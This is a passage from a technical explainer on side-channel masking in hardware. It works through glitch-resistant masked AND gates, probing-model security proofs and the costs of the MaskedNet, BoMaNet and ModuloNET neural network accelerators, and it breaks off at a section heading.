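The circuit needs the terms a₀b₁ and a₁b₀, which combine shares with different indices. It also has to XOR the four products into two shares without exposing a secret value at any intermediate step. An obvious grouping, c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁, leaks b because it equals a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b. The wire carrying c₀ is always 0 when b is 0 and is 1 half the time when b is 1, so its average power consumption depends on b.

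### A correct design that leaks

Elena Trichina's masked AND gate solves this with one fresh random bit r:

c₀ = r

c₁ = (((r ⊕ a₀b₀) ⊕ a₀b₁) ⊕ a₁b₁) ⊕ a₁b₀

The two outputs recombine to ab because r cancels. The circuit must add the terms in the order the brackets give, starting from r and taking one product at a time, so that every intermediate sum contains r and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever a and b are. Dubey and colleagues chose this gate for BoMaNet because it is simple and uses few resources.

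On a chip, the XOR gates all respond at once to whatever is on their inputs, rather than in the order written. Signals arrive at different times because they travel along wires of different lengths and through different numbers of gates. Suppose the first two products arrive while the wire for r still carries a 0. The second XOR gate then briefly outputs a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁), which is the leaky value a₀b from the obvious grouping. When r arrives, the gate's output settles at its proper value and the final result is correct, but the brief wrong value, called a glitch, has already drawn power that depends on b.

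For example, let a₀ = 1, b₀ = 1, b₁ = 0 and r = 1. The second XOR gate should output 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0. Until r arrives, it outputs 1, so its output wire rises and falls once more than it should. If b were 0, the wire would stay at 0 until r arrived, whatever the shares were. This difference is visible in power measurements averaged over many inferences.

Flip-flops in front of the XOR gates fix this by making all of a gate's inputs change on the same clock edge. Each XOR gate after the first receives one stored value that already contains r and one stored product. Dubey and colleagues left out the flip-flops only at the first XOR gate, which combines r with a₀b₀. A glitch there does no harm because the gate never handles two shares of the same variable. The flip-flops make the masked gate slower and larger, although a pipelined design can still start a new operation every clock cycle.

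### What an attacker with a needle can read

Someone has checked each XOR in the repaired gate by eye, but a proof needs a definition of what the attacker can do. *Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) defines an attacker who touches the wires of a smart card with metal needles. The attacker chooses any t wires, reads their values during one run, and may move the needles before the next run. The circuit is secure if a simulator, a procedure with no access to any of the wires, can produce fake readings with exactly the same probabilities as the real ones. The real readings then reveal nothing about the secret, because they could have been generated without knowing it. Most later papers require, more directly, that any t intermediate values be statistically independent of every secret.

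This is called the t-probing model. Ishai and colleagues showed how to convert any circuit of n gates into a secure one whose size is proportional to nt². Their construction uses 2t + 1 shares, and later versions need only t + 1. The model assumes that the attacker cannot probe the small circuits that split the inputs into shares and recombine the outputs.

Unlike a probe, a power trace records a noisy sum over the whole chip. But if the shares leak independently of each other, a circuit that is secure against one probe has an average power draw that doesn't depend on the secret. With enough noise, there is also a bound on how much an attacker learns from the full measurement. *Masking Security Proofs*, a book chapter, describes models in which the attacker gets a noisy reading of every value as the closest to real devices, but notes that proofs in them are difficult, so most designers prove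 security against probes.

Trichina's original gate is secure against one probe by this definition, because every XOR output contains r. However, the definition assumes that each wire has one value per run, and a glitching wire has several. Reparaz, Bilgin and colleagues (2015) therefore gave the attacker a stronger probe in *Consolidating masking schemes*. Placing this glitch-extended probe on a wire reveals every value that the last set of registers feeds into the logic driving that wire. A glitch can make the wire carry many different combinations of those values, so it is simplest to assume the worst case, in which the attacker learns all of them. Faust and colleagues later included this probe in the robust probing model, a general model of physical imperfections.

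A glitch-extended probe on the second XOR gate of the original Trichina design yields r, a₀, b₀ and b₁, and the last two give b. On the repaired gate, the same probe yields r ⊕ a₀b₀ and a₀b₁. The unknown r hides a₀b₀ in the first value, and the second involves only one share of each input. Designers like the glitch-extended probing model because it makes no assumption about wire lengths or gate delays. Dubey and colleagues point out in their coprocessor paper that a proof in this model applies equally to an FPGA and to a custom chip.

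### The DOM AND gate

*An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order* (Gross, Mangard and Korak, 2017) presents an AND gate that needs registers in only one place. The method, domain-oriented masking (DOM), puts all shares numbered 0 in one part of the circuit, called domain 0, and all shares numbered 1 in another, domain 1. Logic inside one domain can't leak, because it never receives more than one share of any value, so designers need to take care only where a value crosses from one domain to the other.

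The gate works in four steps:

1. **Calculation.** It computes all four products. a₀b₀ belongs to domain 0 and a₁b₁ to domain 1, while a₀b₁ and a₁b₀ mix the domains.
2. **Resharing.** It XORs the same fresh random bit r into both mixed products.
3. **Register.** It stores the two results, which stops any glitch from going further.
4. **Compression.** It adds one stored result to the product in each domain.

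With square brackets for the registers, the outputs are

c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ [a₀b₁ ⊕ r]

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ [a₁b₀ ⊕ r]

XORing the two lines cancels r and leaves the XOR of the four products, which equals ab. In the earlier example, a₀ = 0, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 0, so the only product equal to 1 is a₁b₀. If r = 1, the registers hold 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The outputs are then c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0, which XOR to 1, the correct value of ab.

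Checking each of the gate's wires is enough to prove it secure against one glitch-extended probe. The table covers the wires in domain 0, and those in domain 1 are symmetric.

| Probed wire | What the attacker learns | Why a and b stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| a₀b₀ | a₀, b₀ | One share of each input |
| a₀b₁ | a₀, b₁ | One share of each input |
| a₀b₁ ⊕ r, before the register | a₀, b₁, r | One share of each input, and r is unrelated to both |
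| a₀b₁ ⊕ r, after the register | a₀b₁ ⊕ r | r makes it 0 or 1 with equal probability |
| c₀ | a₀, b₀, a₀b₁ ⊕ r | One share of each input, and r hides the rest |

Without the registers, the last row would contain a₀, b₀, b₁ and r, and the attacker could recover b from b₀ and b₁. Even with the registers, an attacker with two probes can break the gate by reading a₀ and a₁.

Threshold implementations, which are older than DOM, protect against glitches without relying on a register inside the gate. Each piece of logic leaves out at least one share of every variable, so no glitch can combine them all. An AND gate then needs three shares for first-order security, while DOM needs two, which is one reason Dubey and colleagues chose DOM for ModuloNET. For security against d probes, DOM uses d + 1 shares and d(d + 1)/2 fresh random bits per AND gate (one for d = 1, three for d = 2). A competing scheme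 with the same number of shares needs (d + 1)² random bits (four and nine). Google's OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, also uses DOM.

### Why secure gadgets can fail together

Checking the wires of one AND gate takes a minute. A masked neural network has many thousands of wires, and a single glitch-extended probe may depend on dozens of bits, each of which doubles the number of cases to check. Designers therefore prove small circuits, called gadgets, secure one at a time and then connect them. However, proving each gadget secure by itself does not guarantee that connecting them adds no new leak.

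In 2019, Moos, Moradi and colleagues showed in *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited* that a single probe can break two DOM gates in a row, even though each gate is secure against one probe on its own. In their example, the first gate computes c = xb, and the second multiplies c by b again. Gross and colleagues had treated a register between the gates as optional. Without one, a probe on the product c₀b₁ in the second gate also picks up the signals that form c₀ in the first. The attacker therefore learns b₁ and x₀b₀, even if the first gate stores its own products in registers. When x₀b₀ is 1, b₀ must also be 1, so the attacker can combine it with b₁ to recover b.

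Moos and colleagues measured the three-share version of this circuit, which should withstand two probes, on an FPGA. They found a clear second-order leak with 500 million traces. After they added all the registers, they found no leak below the third order in another 500 million traces.

An output register fixes the problem because a probe in the second gate then reaches back only as far as that register. The attacker gets b₁ and the final value of c₀, which reveals nothing because it contains the fresh bit r. Dubey and colleagues use DOM with this extra register in their coprocessor.

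Even then, the control logic can undo the protection. Suppose the circuit clears all its registers and then enables them. If the products a₀b₀ and a₁b₁ have no register, they reach the output one clock cycle before the reshared terms. The output register then briefly stores a₀b₀ ⊕ 0, which has no mask, and passes it to the next gate. Moos and colleagues measured this leak too. A designer can prevent it by delaying the output register until the result is complete, or by adding registers for these products so that all the terms arrive together. Faust and colleagues proved that a gate with these added registers is secure and safe to combine for any number of shares. With two shares, it needs six flip-flops, four for the products and two for the outputs, whereas the minimal DOM gate has two.

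### Definitions that survive composition

Researchers predict whether gadgets will combine safely by counting how many input shares the simulator needs to fake the attacker's readings. Barthe and colleagues introduced two security definitions based on this count in 2016. Both consider an attacker who places t₁ probes inside a gadget and t₂ on its output shares, with t₁ + t₂ at most t.

- A gadget is **non-interfering (NI)** if the simulator needs at most t₁ + t₂ shares of each input.
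- It is **strongly non-interfering (SNI)** if the simulator needs at most t₁ shares of each input, so that probes on the outputs cost nothing.

The two DOM gates show why the difference between NI and SNI matters. To simulate a probe on c₀b₁, a simulator needs c₀ and b₁. If the first gate is only NI, simulating c₀ may require one share of each input, possibly including b₀. The simulator would then need both shares of b, and the proof would fail. If the first gate is SNI, the simulator can replace c₀ with a random bit and needs only b₁.

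With an output register, the two-share DOM gate is SNI. The stored c₀ contains r, so a random bit can replace it. The glitching signal just before the register counts as an internal wire, for which the definition allows one share of each input. Without the register, the output glitches and reveals a₀ and b₀, which SNI does not allow for an output.

Designers must still connect SNI gates carefully. The DOM gate requires its two inputs to have independent shares, so a circuit cannot safely use it to multiply x by a rearranged copy of itself. Faust and colleagues describe two ways to build a safe circuit. A designer can mix NI and SNI gadgets, which usually takes further analysis, or can give one input of every SNI multiplication new random shares and carry out all linear operations share by share, which is simpler but uses more resources.

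Gaëtan Cassiers and François-Xavier Standaert proposed probe-isolating non-interference (PINI), a definition that removes the wiring rules. It assigns every internal probe to a share number, and the simulator may use only the input shares with that number. Any circuit made of PINI gadgets is also PINI, so what an attacker with one probe learns about the whole circuit depends on either the shares numbered 0 or those numbered 1, never both. The DOM gate doesn't qualify, because its product a₀b₁ takes share 0 of one input and share 1 of the other. *Hardware Private Circuits* (2021) developed hardware gadgets that designers can connect freely in this way. However, *Efficient and Composable Masked AES S-Box Designs Using Optimized Inverters* reports that composable masking schemes add especially large overheads in area and delay.

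These combined definitions are needed because proving resistance to glitches and safe composition separately is not enough. Moos and colleagues constructed a counterexample from a glitch-resistant gadget, an SNI circuit that renews the shares, and registers. Each part has its own proof, but the combination does not meet the composable definition once glitches are considered. They also found that several published schemes break at higher orders. In one, three probes are always enough to break the scheme, however many shares the designer adds. These higher-order flaws don't affect two-share designs, for which the single-probe check is small enough to do completely.

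A circuit that fails to meet such a definition may still be secure, but its designer can't rely on the gadgets' proofs and has to analyse the whole circuit.

### What the proofs take for granted

Every proof here treats r as a perfect coin toss, independent of everything else and new for each operation. Designers are tempted to reuse random bits because generating them takes area and energy. Suppose that two DOM gates, one computing ab and the other ef, share the same r, and a later XOR gate adds their results. In domain 0 it computes

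(a₀b ⊕ r) ⊕ (e₀f ⊕ r) = a₀b ⊕ e₀f

The mask no longer hides whether b and f are both 0, because the wire is always 0 when they are and 1 half the time otherwise. A real chip gets its random bits from a pseudorandom number generator, and the proof does not show whether that generator is good enough.

The requirement that inputs be independent is just as strict. If both inputs of a DOM gate are the same variable with the same shares, the mixed product is a₀a₁. This product is always 0 when a is 1, because the shares differ, but it is 1 half the time when a is 0, because the shares agree. A fresh random bit can't prevent this leak, because the circuit adds the bit only after computing the product.

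Shares can also combine without glitches, when one overwrites another in a register. If x₁ replaces the Boolean share x₀, the Hamming distance between the old and new values is the number of ones in x₀ ⊕ x₁, which is the secret. Faust and colleagues model this by letting a probe on a register read two successive values. They tested the effect on an FPGA, using a small cipher component masked with three shares. When a register held one share and then a result computed from the other two, a first-order leak appeared. The leak became negligible when they added a random bit to the result before storing it.

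The hardest effect to model is coupling, in which the signal on one wire affects the power draw of its neighbours. Faust and colleagues let a probe read c adjacent wires as well, but they concede that c is hard to determine for a real chip and that nobody had fully demonstrated an attack based on coupling. A proof that covers only glitches assumes that c is zero and that no register holds related shares in succession. Such a proof rules out a class of attacks, but it does not establish how many traces the remaining attacks need. How much harder those attacks become depends on the noise on the device.

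### Checking by machine

Software can now do much of the case-by-case checking. *Automated Verification of Higher-Order Masking in Presence of Physical Defaults* presents a tool that checks masked circuits while accounting for glitches or transitions between register values. SILVER and IronMask analyse individual gadgets and prove which security definitions they satisfy. Another tool, fullVerif, checks whether a large circuit safely connects gadgets whose properties are already known. Together, these tools support the way designers work, checking small parts exhaustively and applying a set of rules to the whole. Exhaustively checking a complete design still becomes impractical as the circuit and the number of shares grow.

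The tools have also lagged behind the definitions. In *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares* (2024), Assael and Elbaz-Vincent built a two-share adder that reuses the same gates every clock cycle, so they had to consider glitches and transitions together. The appropriate definition is O-PINI, a stricter form of PINI in which the simulator must jointly fake the internal probe and all the output shares with the same share number. They found no tool that supported O-PINI, so they proved their gadgets secure by hand.

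## Why is a neural network harder to mask than a cipher?

Arithmetic masking works because the numbers wrap around. In the earlier example, the chip hid the value 13 by subtracting a random share modulo 256, and the result was equally likely to be any of the 256 possible values. Most ciphers already compute in finite sets of values like this one, so their designers can split values into shares without changing the arithmetic. A neural network adds and subtracts ordinary signed integers, which don't wrap around. While building MaskedNet, Dubey and colleagues found that a share of an ordinary integer leaks information through its sign.

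A neuron adds numbers and then tests the sign of the total, and no single kind of share suits both steps. Arithmetic shares make addition easy, but the sign of the total depends on every bit of both shares. Boolean shares make the sign easy to find, but addition takes much more computation because of the carries. Some cryptographic algorithms have the same problem. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent point out that lattice-based cryptography and the SHA-2 hash functions mix integer arithmetic with Boolean logic, and that protecting the mixture adds much more overhead than protecting either kind of operation separately.

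A neural network usually has far more secret values than a cipher. An AES key has at most 256 bits, whereas the MaskedNet network has about 2.9 million weights. A masking scheme that draws new random numbers for every weight would therefore need millions of them for a network of that size.

### What the sign reveals

Let a be an 8-bit pixel, between 0 and 255, and let r be a random number drawn uniformly from the same range. MaskedNet splits the pixel into the shares r and a − r, using ordinary subtraction. The second share can lie anywhere between −255 and 255, so it needs a ninth bit for its sign. It is zero or positive exactly when r is at most a, which is true for a + 1 of the 256 possible values of r:

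P(a − r ≥ 0) = (a + 1) / 256

The probability is 201/256 (78.5%) for a pixel of 200 and 51/256 (19.9%) for a pixel of 50. In a secure scheme, it would be the same for every pixel.

The MaskedNet paper gives the probability of a positive share as 75% for bright pixels and 25% for dark ones, which are averages over the two halves of the range. If a is above 128, half the time r is below 128 and the share is always positive. The other half of the time, both numbers are in the upper half of the range and either sign is equally likely. That gives 50% + 25% = 75%. Averaging the exact formula over the pixels from 128 to 255 gives 75.2%.

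The attacker knows the pixel and wants the weight, which also affects the sign of the result. The circuit keeps the share if the weight is +1 and negates it if the weight is −1. For a pixel of 200, the result is zero or positive 78.5% of the time with a weight of +1, but only 21.9% with a weight of −1. An attacker who averages many traces with bright pixels can therefore look for this difference without knowing the random numbers.

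The lower eight bits of a − r, however, reveal nothing about a on their own, because they equal a − r modulo 256, which is uniformly random.

Changing how the chip draws r does not help much. Dubey and colleagues note that a + r leaks in a similar way to a − r. They also considered shifting the range of r for each pixel so that a − r is always spread evenly between −128 and 127, but the range of r then depends on the pixel. Drawing r from a much wider range would weaken the leak without removing it. With a 16-bit r, the probability of a non-negative share still rises from 1/65,536 for a black pixel to 256/65,536 for a white one. Removing the leak completely would require r to be uniform over all the integers, and no such distribution exists.

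The other solution is to make the network's numbers wrap around. Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues did this in software for a microprocessor in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (2022). They stored weights and activations as fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point, and let them wrap around on overflow, as machine words normally do. A random share can then take any value that fits in the word, so its top bit is as random as the others. They still needed a special masked operation to find the sign of a total. Their masked networks ran about two to five times slower than unmasked ones, including the time to generate random numbers. They also reduced the number of random values needed by making it grow with the number of layers instead of the number of weights.

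### MaskedNet balances the sign bit

MaskedNet keeps ordinary integers and arithmetic shares. Its adder tree first totals the random shares rᵢ of all the pixels, adding or subtracting each one according to its weight. It then does the same with the shares aᵢ − rᵢ. The two totals add up to the neuron's true sum. The tree never combines the two shares of a pixel, and the chip draws new random numbers for every layer.

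To protect the sign bit, Dubey and colleagues used hiding, which tries to make power consumption constant, whereas masking makes it random. They chose wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL), which Tiri and Verbauwhede introduced in 2004 in *A Logic Level Design Methodology for a Secure DPA Resistant ASIC*. WDDL represents each bit with two wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite. Each clock cycle starts with both wires set to 0, and then exactly one rises to 1, so the pair's power draw should be the same whatever the data.

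A WDDL AND gate contains an ordinary AND gate for the true output and an OR gate for the false one, because NOT (A AND B) equals (NOT A) OR (NOT B). When all the inputs are 0, both outputs are 0, so zeros spread through the circuit without a separate reset signal for each gate. WDDL gates also don't glitch, because their inputs can only rise during the second half of the cycle, and an AND or OR gate with rising inputs can switch only once. Inverting a signal needs no gate, because the circuit just swaps the two wires.

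The top bit of a sum is s = x ⊕ y ⊕ c, where x and y are the sign bits of the two numbers and c is the carry from the position below. Dubey and colleagues rewrote this formula using only NAND gates (AND followed by NOT) and replaced each gate with its WDDL version. The lower bits go through an ordinary adder.

Balancing only the top bit may not be enough. Dubey and colleagues regard the sign bit as the only unmasked part of the design, but adding shares spreads the problem to the bit below. If two pixels a and b both have a weight of +1, their shares add up to a + b − (r₁ + r₂), which has ten bits. The sum r₁ + r₂ is not uniform, because middle values are more likely than extreme ones, as with two dice. As a result, the second-highest bit is 1 75% of the time when a + b is 128, but only 25% of the time when a + b is 384. An ordinary adder computes that bit, so its power consumption can depend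 on the pixels and the weights.

WDDL also works only if the two wires of a pair draw the same amount of charge, so they must follow similar routes across the chip. Tiri and Verbauwhede noted that matching the routes is harder on an FPGA, where the wires must use a limited number of existing tracks. *Your Rails Cannot Hide From Localized EM* (Immler, Specht and Unterstein, 2017) found that two-wire logic on FPGAs helps considerably against power measurements but hardly at all against a small electromagnetic probe close to the chip.

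To measure how well the balancing works, Dubey and colleagues recorded 100,000 traces, sorted them by the value of the sign bit and compared the average power of the two groups. After about 40,000 traces, they could tell the groups apart with 99.99% confidence. An attacker would need more traces to recover a weight, because sorting them requires the actual sign bits, which depend on random numbers that the attacker doesn't have. The attacker can only predict from the pixel which sign is more likely. For the share of one uniformly random pixel, the best prediction has a correlation of about 0.58 with the actual bit, which would roughly triple the number of traces needed.

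A second-order attack on the activation function succeeded with only 3,700 traces, so the sign bit is not the design's weakest point. The sign bit still matters because Dubey and colleagues aimed for first-order security, and it is a first-order leak.

### Finding a sign without adding the shares

The activation function depends on the sign of the true sum, but the circuit has only two totals, which it must not add together. Dubey and colleagues solved this with a chain of 19 masked LUTs, one for each bit of the totals. The chain computes the carries that an addition would produce but never outputs an unmasked carry.

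The first LUT reads the lowest bit of each total and a fresh random bit r. The carry is 1 if both lowest bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The LUT outputs r and r ⊕ carry, which are two Boolean shares of the carry. Each later LUT reads the next bit of each total, the two shares of the previous carry and a fresh random bit, and outputs the new carry in the same form. The last LUT uses its carry and the two top bits to compute the sign, and outputs the activation as two Boolean shares.

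For example, suppose the totals are 5 and −7, which are 0101 and 1001 in four-bit two's complement. The lowest bits are both 1, so the first carry is 1. The next position has two zeros and an incoming carry of 1, so it carries out 0. The third position has a 1, a 0 and no incoming carry, so it also carries out 0. The top bits are 0 and 1, so the sign bit of the sum is 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. The sum is therefore negative, which is correct because 5 − 7 = −2. In the actual circuit, a different random bit masks each of these carries.

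Flip-flops after each LUT stop glitches from spreading along the chain. The circuit takes 19 clock cycles to compute one activation, but it can start on a new neuron every cycle.

The activations are now in Boolean shares, but the adder tree needs arithmetic shares for the next layer. To multiply each activation by its weight, the circuit applies XNOR to one of the activation's shares. A set of 512 LUTs then adds the products in pairs and converts each pair's sum to arithmetic shares. The sum can be −2, 0 or 2, and the LUT subtracts a random number between −2 and 1 from it. The sign of the resulting share leaks even more than in the first layer, because the share is always non-negative for a sum of 2, but only 75% of the time for 0 and 25% of the time for −2. These shares go through the same adder tree, with the same WDDL logic for the sign bit.

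In the output layer, the circuit has to find the largest of ten scores, each still split into two shares. Let one score be a₁ + a₂ and another b₁ + b₂. Then a₁ + a₂ > b₁ + b₂ exactly when

(a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) > 0

The circuit can compute both brackets safely because each contains only one share of each score. Suppose a score of 30 has the shares 100 and −70, and a score of 12 has the shares 45 and −33. The brackets are 100 + 33 = 133 and −70 − 45 = −115, and their sum is 18, the difference between the scores. The circuit sends the two brackets through the chain of LUTs, which finds the sign of this sum without the circuit ever computing the sum itself.

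Masking increased the design from 20,296 to 55,508 LUTs (2.7 times as many) and from 18,733 to 33,290 flip-flops (1.8 times). Most of the extra LUTs are in the activation and conversion circuits. An inference takes 7,248 cycles instead of 3,192, mainly because the shares go through the tree one at a time. The paper's abstract gives factors of 2.8 for latency and 2.3 for area, which seem to be swapped.

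### BoMaNet masks every addition

In their second design, BoMaNet, Dubey and colleagues replaced arithmetic shares with Boolean shares throughout. The sign bit is therefore masked like any other bit, with its own uniformly random share, and no part of the design relies on balanced wires. They call BoMaNet the first fully masked neural network accelerator.

With Boolean masking, the circuit has to build every addition out of XOR and AND gates. The basic unit is a full adder, which adds three bits: a and b from the two numbers, and c, the carry from the position below. It outputs a sum bit S and a carry C:

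S = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

C = ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca

The carry should be 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. The formula gives this result because the number of products equal to 1 is always zero, one or three.

The sum bit needs only XOR gates, so the circuit can compute its shares separately:

S₀ = a₀ ⊕ b₀ ⊕ c₀

S₁ = a₁ ⊕ b₁ ⊕ c₁

The carry contains three AND operations. The circuit computes each with a repaired Trichina gate, and each gate uses its own fresh random bit. Let the gates output the shares d₀, d₁ for ab, e₀, e₁ for bc, and f₀, f₁ for ca. What remains is again only XOR, so the circuit can group the terms by share:

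C₀ = d₀ ⊕ e₀ ⊕ f₀

C₁ = d₁ ⊕ e₁ ⊕ f₁

For example, the inputs a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 could have the shares (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then S₀ = 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and S₁ = 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, so the sum bit is 0. If the three random bits are 1, 0 and 1, the gates output the shares (1, 0) for ab, (0, 0) for bc and (1, 1) for ca. This gives C₀ = 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0 and C₁ = 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, so the carry is 1. The result is binary 10, or two, which equals 1 + 1 + 0.

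Twenty full adders in a row make a 20-bit adder. Each passes its carry to the next, so designers call this a ripple-carry adder.

The rest of the network is simpler than in MaskedNet. The activation function inverts one share of the top bit, and the shares need no conversion between layers. To compare two scores, the circuit subtracts one from the other on the same masked adder and uses the sign of the result to choose the larger. It also stores the winning digit in shares.

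The first layer needs one more masked component. For each weight, the circuit uses nine masked LUTs, one per bit, to choose between the pixel and its negative. Each LUT reads a bit of the pixel, the matching bit of the negative, the weight and a fresh random bit r. It outputs r and the chosen bit XORed with r. The pixel and the weight enter the LUT unmasked, so the security of this step depends on what happens inside the LUT. Dubey and colleagues assume that each LUT operation is atomic, meaning that the output changes from the old value to the new one without glitches.

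BoMaNet avoids MaskedNet's sign leak, but it needs much more hardware and randomness for addition, the most common operation in the network. One inference takes about 2.8 million additions and only 3,030 activations. Dubey and colleagues later estimated in the ModuloNET paper that a 15-bit adder with Boolean masking takes 716 LUTs, 788 flip-flops and 45 random bits per clock cycle. Arithmetic masking needs only a second ordinary adder of five to ten LUTs and 15 random bits. They put BoMaNet's total demand at 73 random bits per cycle, or over 200 million for one image.

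### Working on 101 neurons at once

A masked full adder takes five clock cycles, so the 20-bit adder takes 100. It can accept two new numbers every cycle, but this does not help with a running total, because each addition needs the result of the one before. Storing the total takes another cycle, so the circuit could add only one number every 101 cycles. A neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 inputs, so it would take 784 × 101 = 79,184 cycles. An ordinary adder needs 784 cycles for the same work, so the slowdown is 101-fold, although the paper gives it as 784-fold.

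Different neurons do not depend on each other, so BoMaNet keeps the adder busy by interleaving their additions. The adder starts the first addition for neuron 1 on cycle 1, for neuron 2 on cycle 2, and so on up to neuron 101. By then the result for neuron 1 is ready, so the adder starts neuron 1's second addition on cycle 102. Each neuron's additions still happen in the right order. BoMaNet has 1,010 neurons in each hidden layer so that they divide into exactly ten groups of 101.

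The output layer has ten neurons, so 91 of every 101 cycles in that layer are wasted. With 1,010 inputs and a bias per neuron, the wasted cycles add up to about 92,000, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in latency from 2.85 million to 2.94 million cycles. Dubey and colleagues report the increase as 3.5%.

Masking increased the design from 1,833 to 9,833 LUTs (5.4 times as many) and from 1,125 to 7,624 flip-flops (6.8 times as many). The interleaving logic accounts for about two-thirds of the added LUTs and 62% of the added flip-flops, the PRNG for 14% and 20%, and the masked adder for only 12% and 16%.

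The interleaving logic is so large because the circuit must store 101 unfinished totals. Each total has 20 bits in two shares, so they take 101 × 20 × 2 = 4,040 flip-flops, the number the paper reports for this part. The circuit also needs thousands of LUTs to select the right total on each cycle. Most of the area that masking adds in BoMaNet therefore comes from the masked adder's delay rather than its gates.

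### Faster adders

A faster adder would leave fewer totals to store, even if the adder were larger. Dubey and colleagues tested this in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, their follow-up to BoMaNet, by replacing the ripple-carry adder with a masked Kogge–Stone adder, which computes the carries in parallel.

A Kogge–Stone adder first computes two bits for each position. The generate bit g = ab is 1 if the position produces a carry by itself. The propagate bit p = a ⊕ b is 1 if the position passes on a carry from below. The adder then combines neighbouring positions into groups. A group of two generates a carry if the upper position generates one, or if the lower position generates one and the upper position passes it on:

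G = g₁ ⊕ p₁g₀

A group of two positions passes on a carry from below only if both positions do, so P = p₁p₀. Each further step doubles the size of the groups, so five steps cover 20 bits, whereas a carry in a ripple-carry adder has to travel through all 20 positions. The masked version replaces every AND gate with a Trichina gate. It needs more of these gates than a masked ripple-carry adder, so it uses more random bits.

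| | Ripple-carry | Kogge–Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Adder delay (cycles) | 100 | 31 |
| Totals stored at once | 101 | 32 |
| LUTs in the adder | 929 | 1,572 |
| LUTs in the PRNG | 1,188 | 3,112 |
| LUTs for interleaving | 5,486 | 1,792 |
| LUTs in the whole design | 9,818 | 8,740 |
| Flip-flops in the whole design | 7,709 | 7,493 |

The Kogge–Stone figures include shuffling, another countermeasure, which adds only 16 LUTs. The interleaving logic shrinks to a third of its former size, but the larger adder and the extra random numbers offset most of the saving.

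According to the paper's abstract, the new adder reduces the area-delay overhead from 5.4 to 4.7 times, but those figures are the increase in LUTs alone, which Dubey and colleagues consider the scarcer resource on this FPGA. Counting LUTs and flip-flops together and multiplying by the number of cycles gives a smaller improvement, from about 6.1 to 5.7 times.

A third version, built with Trichina gates, saved much more area, reducing LUTs in the whole design by a factor of 2.7 and flip-flops by a factor of 3. A Trichina gate has only five inputs (four shares and a random bit), so it fits into a single LUT without internal flip-flops. However, when Dubey and colleagues tested a full adder made from these gates, it leaked after about 270,000 traces, which they attribute to glitches inside the LUTs.

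This result weakens BoMaNet's assumption that LUTs are atomic, since both designs run on the same FPGA. The masked LUTs in BoMaNet's first layer compute a different function, so the result doesn't prove that they leak, but a designer cannot assume they are secure. MaskedNet's chain of 19 LUTs also relies on nothing leaking inside a LUT, and most of its LUTs have five inputs.

Dubey and colleagues suggest the leaky gate could still be good enough for a neural network. They argue that an attacker can steal a network with a few million queries and no power measurements, so protecting it against more traces than that is pointless. But the gate leaked after only 270,000 traces, and the query attack they cite doesn't work on BNNs.

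### Comparing the two designs

Hardware designers often multiply a circuit's area by its delay, because they can usually trade one for the other. Dubey and colleagues compared BoMaNet with MaskedNet in this way, using LUTs plus flip-flops as the area and clock cycles as the delay. MaskedNet's product was about 100 times lower by their estimate, or 80 times lower when calculated from the published figures. In the BoMaNet paper, they attributed the gap to BoMaNet masking every operation at the gate level, while MaskedNet masks only part of the design.

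Most of the gap has nothing to do with masking. MaskedNet adds hundreds of numbers at once, whereas BoMaNet has a single adder, and the unprotected versions already differ by a factor of 68:

| Design | LUTs + flip-flops | Cycles | Area × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, unprotected | 39,029 | 3,192 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| MaskedNet, masked | 88,798 | 7,248 | 6.4 × 10⁸ |
| BoMaNet, unprotected | 2,958 | 2.85 million | 8.4 × 10⁹ |
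| BoMaNet, masked | 17,457 | 2.94 million | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ |

The unprotected BoMaNet design is 13 times smaller than MaskedNet's but takes about 890 times as long. It uses one adder instead of hundreds, but its control logic does not shrink in proportion, so its area-latency product is much higher even before masking.

It is fairer to compare each masked design with its own unprotected version. Protection multiplied the area-delay product by about 5.2 for MaskedNet and 6.1 for BoMaNet. The follow-up paper makes the same correction and reports that BoMaNet's factor is 1.18 times MaskedNet's, or 1.08 times with the Kogge–Stone adder. By this measure, the overhead factor for masking every operation was only about a fifth higher than for masking most of them and balancing the sign bit.

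## Can the network be redesigned so that masking costs less?

MaskedNet and BoMaNet add masking to an existing network. In their next design, ModuloNET, Dubey and colleagues changed the network's arithmetic to make it easier to mask. A chip designer can't change a cipher this way, because a device with its own version of AES couldn't exchange encrypted messages with devices that use the standard version. The owner of a neural network can change how it computes its answers, as long as the answers are still right.

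ModuloNET computes every sum modulo a fixed number K, so values wrap around within the range 0 to K − 1 and there is no sign bit to leak. Each arithmetic share is equally likely to take any of the K values, whatever the pixel is. Negating a share for a weight of −1 leaves all K values equally likely, so a single share reveals nothing about the weight either.

The chip can add up each set of shares with an ordinary adder, as MaskedNet does. But the rest of the network was designed for numbers that can be negative, and wrapping causes four problems there.

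### What goes wrong when sums wrap around

Wrapping loses information. With K = 16, totals of 3, 19 and −13 all become 3, and the circuit can't tell them apart afterwards.

It also makes the sign activation function useless. The function outputs +1 for any non-negative input, and the numbers from 0 to K − 1 are all non-negative, so every neuron would output +1 for every image.

Batch normalisation also stops working. It shifts and rescales each neuron's totals to centre them on zero, which makes training faster and more stable. Wrapping turns a total of −1 into K − 1 but leaves +1 unchanged, so two nearly equal totals end up at opposite ends of the range, and shifting and rescaling can't bring them back together.

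Finally, the output layer picks the wrong digit. A slightly negative score wraps around to a number close to K, and every negative score ends up above every positive one. Unlikely digits are then ranked as the most likely.

### A threshold at K/2

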